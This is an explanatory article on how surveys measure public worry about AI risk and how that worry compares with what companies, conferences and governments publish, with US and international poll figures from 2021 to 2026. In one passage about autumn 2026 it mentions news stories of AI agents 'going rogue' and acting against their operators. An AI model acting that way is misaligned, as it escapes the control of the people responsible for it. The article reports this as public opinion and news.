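# Public concern about AI risk and how official institutions describe it

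## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the worry that people outside the field express about harm from AI. Pollsters measure it with surveys. Academic conferences, AI companies and governments describe AI risk in papers, company reports, laws and speeches, and researchers measure these descriptions by reading the texts and counting what is in them. Comparing the two means comparing survey answers with passages in documents, which are different kinds of evidence, so it matters exactly what was counted in each.

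### What a survey can measure

Surveys about AI measure at least five things, which need not rise and fall together. One is awareness, which means having heard of something, whether or not one worries about it. For its survey report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked US adults in June and July 2026, "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" 76% answered a moderate amount or more, and 43% answered "a lot" or "a great deal". The level of awareness therefore depends on which answers the pollster counts. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) counts people who have heard or read "a lot", and they make up 53% of adults in Singapore and 4% in Bangladesh. Both questions are about AI in general, and someone who has read a great deal about chatbots may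 never have come across the idea that AI could escape human control.

Concern here means telling a survey that one is worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, when the other options were more excited than concerned, or equally both. That question names no particular harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a narrower question about losing one's own job or hours to AI, and 29% were very or somewhat worried. But 30% of that sample did not work, so the share among people with jobs was about 41%. Pew also found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years, but this is a forecast rather than a measure of concern, since a person can expect it without fearing for their own job.

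Salience is how readily a risk comes to mind unprompted, or how high it ranks among other problems. The polling company Gallup (2026) measures it by asking "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. In *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running record of the replies, 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology in the autumn of 2026. A prompted question names the risk, so people who had not been thinking about it may say they are worried.

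Estimated probability is the number a respondent gives for how likely an outcome is. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely they thought it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the question. Because the question combines two outcomes, a respondent who thinks disempowerment is likely and extinction very unlikely can give only one number for both.

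Policy preference is what people want done. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 68% said too little.

The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) used several of these measures with the same 2,407 US adults in June 2023. It estimated that 59% of the population agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that 68% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. When asked for the chance of extinction by 2100, people most commonly answered around 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean 26% because a long tail of people gave high figures. In an earlier survey that used a verbal scale instead of percentages, 66% had picked "not at all likely". A journalist could accurately report any one of these measures and write that most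 Americans take extinction seriously, that most are not worried, or that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of human extinction.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard account in psychology that divides an attitude into what a person thinks, feels and does. It notes that none of these translates directly into the others. It also reports that the vast majority of survey questions about AI are about what people think, so there is much less polling on how AI makes them feel or what they would do.

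### Kinds of risk

Present harms are those already occurring, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, fraud and false content. Job loss is partly a present harm and partly a forecast, and pollsters usually ask about it separately. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for instance to break into a bank. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Many of the arguments about it concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans, and the wider term "existential risk" also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

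Extinction is an outcome, while misuse and loss of control are routes to harm that could each, in principle, lead to extinction. Poll questions do not always distinguish between them. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, from March 2026, includes a clear loss-of-control question about AI eventually taking control of humans. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which respondents rated several dangers separately. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs and 33% of human extinction. The hacking question does not specify whether a criminal directs the AI or the AI acts by itself, so classifying the 73% as concern about either misuse or loss of control would require a guess.

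### Two research communities and one sentence

Two communities of researchers study these risks. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability, privacy and social effects, and so mostly on present harms. AI safety focuses on making AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with human intentions, and its researchers write more about loss of control and extinction. Some people work in both.

Their disagreement became widely visible on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction to be "a global priority", on a par with other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who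 had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, objected to the emphasis on AI as an agent, particularly from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies building it. Other critics wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

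Pollsters have reused the CAIS statement many times because it is short and famous. It is a claim about priorities and contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can consistently agree with it. People who disagree with it do not necessarily think AI is harmless. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, respondents explained their disagreement in their own words. Common reasons were that other threats were more pressing and that AI was not a threat yet, though it might become one.

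### Official words and private views

Institutional discourse means what organisations publish or say in an official capacity, as distinct from what their members believe. Altman's signature on the Statement is evidence of what he was willing to endorse in May 2023, but it does not make the Statement an OpenAI document. Managers and lawyers normally review a company report before its release. A conference paper has to fit the organisers' chosen topics, and a minister speaks for a government. Staff may also choose to keep quiet. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces the Statement's preamble, which includes the remark that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks".

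Employees may be more or less worried about AI risk than their employer's published warnings suggest. A study of company documents therefore shows only what companies publish. Learning what staff believe requires asking them, preferably with a promise of anonymity.

### How a poll becomes a percentage

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022) distinguishes two ways of finding respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster selects at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses. The Annenberg and Pew surveys of Americans use panels of this type, whose members answer repeated surveys. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers. Rethink Priorities recruited one on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and offered £0.60 for about four minutes. It advertised the survey only as "A survey about current attitudes"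 to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI.

Pew Research Center (2023) tested the two approaches by giving the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and comparing the answers with benchmark figures for the population. It found that the opt-in samples were about half as accurate as the probability panels. No such benchmark exists for worry about AI, so it is unknown how far opt-in polls err on that subject.

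Every pollster then weights the answers. If young men make up 10% of the population and 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification. A statistical model predicts the answer for each combination of age, sex, education and other traits, and the analysts add up the predictions in proportion to how common each combination is in the population. Either method corrects only for the traits it includes. If people who join online panels like technology more than other people of the same age and education do, weighting by age and education does not remove that bias.

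Sampling error is the part of a poll's uncertainty that comes from interviewing only some people. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.98/√*n*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, had 2,051 respondents. The formula gives a maximum margin of about ±2.2 points for that sample size, while CBS News and its polling partner YouGov reported ±2.5.

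The difference comes from weighting. Counting some answers more than others makes a sample less precise than its size suggests. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance, and the margin of error grows with its square root. Here the implied design effect is about 1.3, which makes the poll about as precise as an equally weighted sample of 1,500 people. The poll for CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), four months earlier, had 13 more respondents but a wider margin, ±2.7 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes its design effect, 1.67, which raises the margin for 1,320 adults from ±2.7 to ±3.48 points. Its 213 respondents under 30 would have a margin of nearly 9 points if the same design effect held for them.

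Changes over time are even less certain, because both polls contribute error. The share of Americans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little about AI went from 65% in the spring to 68% in the summer, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.1 to +7.2 points, so there may have been no change.

Even a correctly calculated margin of error doesn't account for bad question wording, refusals or the bias of volunteers. AAPOR's *Building trust through more realistic expectations* says the published margin "is usually too small". The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to report a total margin based on mean square error, which is the sampling variance plus the square of the bias. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. The problem is worse for opt-in polls because the formula for the margin assumes random selection. AAPOR (2023) describes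 a substitute, the credibility interval, whose assumptions "may be difficult to validate". The pollster Langer (2026) quotes the association's view that a sampling margin for an opt-in poll is misleading. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, so its ±2.5 is best read as the margin that would apply if weighting had removed all the bias.

### How researchers count what institutions write

Hand coding starts with a list of categories and a written rule for each. Two or more people separately read the same texts, assign them to categories and compare their choices. If they often disagree about a category, its rule is too vague and they rewrite it.

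Pollsters treat open answers in the same way, and their results depend heavily on the categories. For Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Americans named the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. The coders put 29% under chatbots, 8% under robots and science fiction, and 4% under negative views of AI. They counted mentions of *The Terminator* as science fiction, though some people who gave that answer may well have been expressing a fear.

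Automated classification uses a computer to sort texts. The crudest method is a keyword search. A search for "extinction" catches papers about endangered species and misses a speech that refers to "the end of humanity" instead. A trained classifier learns from texts that people have already coded, and a language model can work from a description of the categories. Napolitan News (2026), for example, sorts voters' answers about the most important issue with a tool built on Google's Gemini model. Errors matter most for rare topics. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 papers are about extinction risk, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The 99 false hits raise the apparent share of papers from 1% to about 2%.

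Studies usually report the share of papers, documents or speeches that mention a risk. Unless coders also record the length of each mention, one sentence in an hour-long speech counts as much as a speech entirely about the risk. Readers also can't tell from a count of mentions whether an author raised the risk to dismiss it, or whether the author believes what the text says. The absence of mentions is even harder to interpret. A medical imaging conference may have no papers on extinction because its members think the idea is absurd, or because the topic is outside the conference's scope.

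Comparing such counts with polls creates another mismatch. Nobody gives legislators a list of dangers before they speak, so mentions in speeches are better compared with answers to an unprompted question such as Gallup's. Setting the 33% of Americans who rate extinction a high risk when a pollster names it against a small share of speeches that mention it compares concern with salience. The public might mention extinction just as rarely if someone counted its unprompted remarks.

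### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

The public and an institution can differ in how much they worry about AI, which risks they put first, or what they want done. Any of these differences can exist without the others. A government and its citizens might be equally worried, but the government about foreign hackers and the citizens about jobs. Or they might rank the risks the same way and still disagree about a ban.

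Reports often present a finding about one gap as a finding about another. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) does this. The online magazine polled 3,008 registered voters and found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, 6% named AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. A voter can care about AI and still leave it out of their top two issues because health care and housing costs matter more to them. The figures also imply that about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI. That leaves roughly 4% who named AI without thinking extinction likely, presumably because of some other risk.

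Worry about AI risk is also an unreliable guide to support for policy. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the Statement on AI Risk may not support the measures needed to make reducing that risk a real priority, and that others may support particular safeguards while rejecting the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

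## How many people outside the field worry about AI?

About half of American adults say they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country of a 37-country survey, a little over a third say so, and in South Korea and India the share has been below a fifth. More Americans express concern when pollsters ask about particular fears. In the United States, 64% think AI is developing too fast, and 73% are at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival.

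### The American trend since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults on 22–28 June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, when the series began. Another 37% felt both equally, so nearly nine in ten were at least as concerned as excited. The remaining respondents included 9% who were more excited.

Most of the rise came early, and among Americans aged 30 and over it came mainly in the first two years of the series. Half of Americans were already more concerned than excited when Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) covered Pew's results in October 2025. But Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that the share among 18- to 34-year-olds rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Over the same two years it stayed level or fell in the older groups, so any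 national increase since 2024 comes from young adults.

Expectations about jobs have changed more recently, and across most age groups. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64. Americans aged 65 and over are a bit less likely to expect losses, though most do.

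Americans are more likely to see AI as a serious risk to society than to themselves. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 US adults online on 7–16 October 2025. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, 35% thought so for the average American, and 24% thought so for themselves.

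Two polls about the pace of AI help to show whether the news of autumn 2026 changed many minds. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew asked 5,119 adults about the speed of AI on 17–23 February 2026. 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development of advanced AI, and stories about AI agents going rogue were spreading. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked a similar question on 24–28 September, and 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

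The share worried about speed was thus almost the same before and after the warnings. Almost nobody was unsure in AP-NORC's poll, which offered three answers, whereas 16% were unsure in Pew's, so comparing the two could hide a modest change in either direction, but there is no sign of a surge. Quinnipiac University also found little change when it asked people in March and September whether they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good.

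### Fear that AI could end humanity

Poll results vary more on questions about human survival. The news site Politico commissioned the London firm Public First to poll 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September 2026, while the warnings were in the headlines. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The published margin of error of ±2.2 points does not account for weighting or for bias in who takes online polls.

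Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Because the question asked only about what AI "could potentially" do, someone who thinks the danger is remote can still be somewhat concerned about it.

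The two polls agree better than their headline figures of 63% and 73% suggest. Public First's top two answers add up to 37%, close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. Other pollsters who asked for a strong answer got somewhat less. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, a third of Americans rated the risk of extinction as high, and 27% of the voters whom The Argument polled in late May and early June thought extinction likely. A reasonable reading is that between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans take the danger very seriously, and that at least as many again will grant some risk if a pollster raises it. (How much the wording contributes is a question for the next section.)

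In May 2023, during the first wave of public debate, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That is close to the current 63%, but the two figures don't show whether the fear has grown, because the 2023 question had no graded scale and was about civilisation, which could collapse without humanity dying out.

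Better evidence comes from YouGov polls of Americans in 2023 and September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Even in September 2026, when rogue AI agents were in the news, more Americans told Quinnipiac they were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). The question made respondents choose which worried them more, though, and many presumably worry about both. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

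### Who worries more

Political party used to make little difference to Americans' concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been somewhat more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited since 2021, but that the two parties had drawn level by June 2025. In October 2025, the Wisconsin researchers found that the parties had nearly identical views of AI's risks. The polls of September 2026 no longer show such close agreement.

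| When | What people said | Democratic or liberal side | Republican or conservative side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | YouGov |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans | Pew Research Center |
| October 2025 | AI very or extremely risky for society | 49% of Democrats | 47% of Republicans | Eom and colleagues |
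| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | The Express Tribune |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters of Democrats | About half of Republicans | Los Angeles Times |

The rows cover different questions, and only YouGov's two can be compared directly. Still, all three gaps from September 2026 are at least ten points and run in the same direction, while the earlier ones are three points or less. President Trump may have contributed by dismissing warnings about existential risk and opposing a slowdown in development. Age may also have contributed. Concern has risen mostly among young adults, who lean left, and that would raise the liberal figure even if no politician had influenced anyone.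 Telling these explanations apart would require figures split by age and ideology together. Most Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, so the two sides differ in degree.

Concern about AI in the United States now varies with age on some measures. On Pew's general question, adults under 30 are about as concerned as people in their 30s and 40s and people over 65. But younger adults are more pessimistic about what AI will do to the country. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect on society over 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. In the Wisconsin survey, the share who saw AI as very or extremely risky for society fell steadily with age, from 57% at 18–25 to 44% at 65 and over. Generation Z was also the most pessimistic group about jobs in the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*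 (2026).

In much of the world, older people still worry more about AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) lists 15 countries where people aged 50 and over are more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be primarily concerned. But the American pattern may be spreading. In Sweden, the share of adults under 35 who were more concerned than excited rose from 24% to 45% in one year, overtaking the share among people over 50, which rose from 36% to 43%. Young people also became more worried in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia, although older people there are still more concerned.

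Women worry somewhat more than men. In the Wisconsin survey, 51% of women and 45% of men considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, which covers 25 countries in 2025, lists women among the groups particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. In a nine-country survey reported in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, men were more positive about AI than women in every country. The Social Europe article suggests that women may be reacting to deepfakes and harassment, which mainly target them. This is plausible, but a difference in general attitudes can't confirm it.

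Concern about AI varies little with education in the United States. The share who saw AI as very or extremely risky for society was 48% among people with a high school education or less, 49% among those with some college and 48% among those with a four-year degree. Across the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people with less education were more likely to be primarily concerned about AI. In many middle-income countries, however, educated and better-off people are more likely to expect job losses. Much of that difference arises because people with less education and income more often say they are unsure.

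British data show more clearly how circumstances affect worry. In *BSA 42*, part of the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked about eight specific uses of AI instead of AI in general. People on low incomes were more concerned than others about all eight. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. The researchers connect this with evidence that such systems are biased against ethnic minorities. People on the left were more concerned than people on the right about most of the uses, including mental health chatbots (68% compared with 59%). After the researchers adjusted for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, the link with politics remained for nearly all of the uses, but it was fairly weak.

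The particular use mattered much more. *BSA 42* scores each use from −3 to +3 by subtracting a respondent's concern from the benefit they see. Among people on both the left and the right, AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan scored about +1.3 or +1.4, and driverless cars scored −0.7. A single national figure for concern about AI averages over differences this large.

### More use, but no less worry

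The share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, and about a quarter of adults now use one every day. ChatGPT use alone rose from 18% of adults in 2023 to 44% in 2026. This wider use has evidently not reassured the country as a whole. During those years, general concern stayed roughly level among people over 30 and rose among young people, who use chatbots the most.

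Yet people who use AI heavily are less worried than others. In a Gallup survey published in September 2026, 68% of Americans who use AI daily were worried about it, compared with 80% of less frequent users. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave, *The New York Times*) reports that the heaviest users were the least anxious in almost every country. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so these results do not show that using AI reduces worry. If it did, worry should have fallen as chatbots spread, unless bad news about AI raised it just as fast.

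People who had never used AI were less worried (74%) than occasional users, which complicates both accounts. Some non-users may not think about AI much.

### Other Western countries

Public First asked Politico's questions on the same days in September 2026 in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the results, between 55% and 65% of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent.

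Overall levels of concern are similar across the six countries, but a larger share of Americans thought humanity's destruction almost certain. The American figure was 17% and the six-country average was 12%, so the other five must average about 11%. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same poll, puts the share who saw at least a moderate risk at up to nearly two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada.

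Views on pausing AI development were also similar across countries. Respondents chose between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%. Supporters of different parties disagreed less in Europe and Canada than in the United States.

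YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain that month after a week of warnings about the technology. An earlier YouGov comparison of nine countries, *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, found that people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia were consistently more negative than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents in most of the countries expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. They were typically most positive about its impact on healthcare and everyday tasks.

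Pew's annual comparisons show some of these countries catching up with the United States. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited rose by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia. Interviews outside the United States ended on 13 May 2026, so the September warnings came too late to affect these increases.

### Where concern is low

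Two large surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. Pew interviewed more than 42,000 adults in 36 countries between February and May, and added its American surveys to bring the total to 37 countries. Across these countries, a median of 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. In almost every country, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited. Gallup also covered 37 countries, surveying at least 1,000 people in each, but its partner was Microsoft, which has a stake in AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summarizes Gallup's results as optimism outweighing concern.

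Much of the disagreement comes from how the two organisations count feelings. Gallup let people report several emotions and grouped curiosity with happiness and excitement. On average, 72% felt at least one of these three, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Someone alarmed by AI can easily be curious about it too. Pew made people say whether their excitement or concern was stronger, and only about 14% in the median high-income country were more excited. When Gallup tested a choice between "more hopeful" and "more worried", participants objected to having to pick one, and a woman in India described herself as 70% hopeful and 30% worried.

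The surveys also cover different countries. Gallup's includes China and Vietnam, which Pew's does not. More than 90% of respondents in each of those two countries believed AI would mostly make daily life better, as did more than two-thirds in Nigeria, Israel and Singapore, but only 36% of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful. The seven Western high-income countries in Gallup's survey dominated its ranking of the most concerned, with the United States first.

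Many people in a country can expect bad results from AI even when few are primarily concerned about it. South Koreans are among the most likely in Pew's survey to expect job losses and greater inequality. Yet 61% of them are equally concerned and excited and 21% are primarily excited, which leaves at most 18% who are primarily concerned. In 2025 the primarily concerned share was 16%, the lowest of the 25 countries, followed by India at 19%.

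Many people in middle-income countries have no view on AI yet. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, including India, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. A median of 40% in the high-income countries were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31% in the middle-income ones. The difference was larger on jobs, with 55% in the high-income countries expecting losses and 36% in the middle-income ones. But 34% in the middle-income countries were unsure about jobs, compared with 22% in the high-income ones.

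Excluding respondents who were unsure gives roughly 71% and 55%, so they account for only a small part of the difference. This calculation is approximate because the medians for different answers can come from different countries. People in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, which are among the poorest countries in the survey, were especially unlikely to expect job losses.

These views could change as more people hear about AI, but it is hard to predict how. Pew Research Center found that the share of people in Nigeria who had heard or read a lot about AI grew by 14 percentage points in a year. In many countries, the people who know most about AI are more optimistic in general but also more likely to expect job losses. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26% were primarily concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. Across countries, however, awareness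 and concern are both higher in the richer ones.

Pew and Gallup evidently reached more than city dwellers with internet access, which makes their low figures more meaningful. In the median middle-income country in Pew's survey, 28% had heard nothing at all about AI, and in the median country in Gallup's, 57% had never tried it. An online panel would include few such people. Pew Research Center's survey from the previous year, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), used nationally representative samples, with interviews mostly by phone or face to face.

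The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), takes its figures on global sentiment from the polling company Ipsos. In 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while the share who said such products made them nervous rose to 52%. Southeast Asian countries were among the most optimistic. Ipsos polls mainly online, and its samples in many middle-income countries are more urban, educated and well-off than the population. This probably exaggerates optimism in Southeast Asia, because better-informed people tend to feel more positive about AI.

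There is little independent evidence about public opinion in China, and people there may have been reluctant to tell Gallup about concerns over a technology that their government promotes. Husan Chahal, a researcher at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. That might make people sincerely more hopeful or more careful about what they tell an interviewer.

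People in these regions do express some worry about AI when pollsters ask them to rank problems. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This is compatible with the finding that 1% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem unprompted, because a ranking question reminds people of AI.

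None of these surveys measures the share of the world's people who worry about AI. A median counts each country once, so Israel has the same influence on it as India. China and India have about a third of the world's people, and the available polls put concern in both well below the Western level. Weighting countries by population would therefore probably produce a figure lower than Pew's 37%.

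## What do people mean when they say they are worried?

Many people who tell a pollster that AI could end humanity would not have mentioned it unprompted, and in 2023 few Americans said that AI troubled them in daily life. In poll after poll, more people support slowing AI development than oppose it. But the share who want it stopped ranges from very small to almost half, depending on which other answers the pollster offers.

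### With and without a prompt

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Only 9% named AI or robots, about the same share as named natural disasters and far below the 25% who named asteroids and other cosmic events.

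In 2023, YouGov had instead shown British people a list of threats and let them pick up to three. 17% picked AI or robots, nearly double the share who named AI in Rethink Priorities' open survey. The list may have had a larger effect than that suggests, because most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked two threats, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' named three. Fewer picks per person should mean lower percentages, and climate change did score lower on the list, at 38%, but AI still scored higher. Nuclear war also scored higher, at 55%, but many people in the open survey had written only "war", which the researchers counted separately.

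Rethink Priorities offers two possible explanations. People may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find the idea plausible when they see it on a list, or they may have thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly. In an earlier poll, from April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults what percentage of Americans believed that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held that belief themselves. The gap could mean that a few respondents hid this belief out of embarrassment but still attributed it to others, or equally that people overestimate how frightened others are.

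Newer open-ended questions are about national problems rather than extinction. In September 2026, 30% of Americans told Gallup that the government or poor leadership was the country's most important problem, and 13% said inflation. The advancement of computers or technology was named by 1%, up from less than 0.5% in May, June and July. But unemployment also got 1%, as did the environment, pollution and climate change combined, so the figure is a poor guide to concern.

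AI also ranks low when pollsters do remind people of it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues, although half the voters thought it was moving too fast. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that it ranked 29th of 39 issues in January, but no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. The 15-country survey in which AI ranked above immigration may have come out so differently because it asked about the next five years. People can reasonably expect AI to become a serious problem without thinking it is one now.

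A single answer can leave out much of what a person thinks about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, was mainly concerned that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. A coder who recorded only his first concern would classify him as worried about jobs, but a pollster who asked him about killer machines might well classify him as worried about extinction.

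### What "worried" covers

A YouGov poll in spring 2023 found 18% of Americans very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take this question to be about how likely they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

The April 2023 poll therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. It asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. Most (72%) said a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. Yet 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Asked about AI's overall effect, 48% expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good.

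Among these respondents, worry was most strongly correlated with expecting AI to do more harm than good overall, less strongly with expecting extinction, and least with expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. This suggests that everyday worry was mostly about nearer and more ordinary harms, though answers to the good-or-harm question may reflect every kind of complaint about AI. The poll also included no comparison with other dangers, and perhaps few Americans worry about nuclear war from day to day either. It was taken less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, so the 72% figure is dated and may now be far too high.

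More recent surveys let people explain their concerns. In June 2025, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* groups their reasons. The most common, at 27%, was that AI weakens human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. These are shares of the 57%, so the control answers come from about 10% of all adults. Even that figure overstates concern about loss of control in the sense AI risk researchers use. For example, one man whom Pew quotes under this heading feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a worry about politicians at least as much as about machines that people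 can't control.

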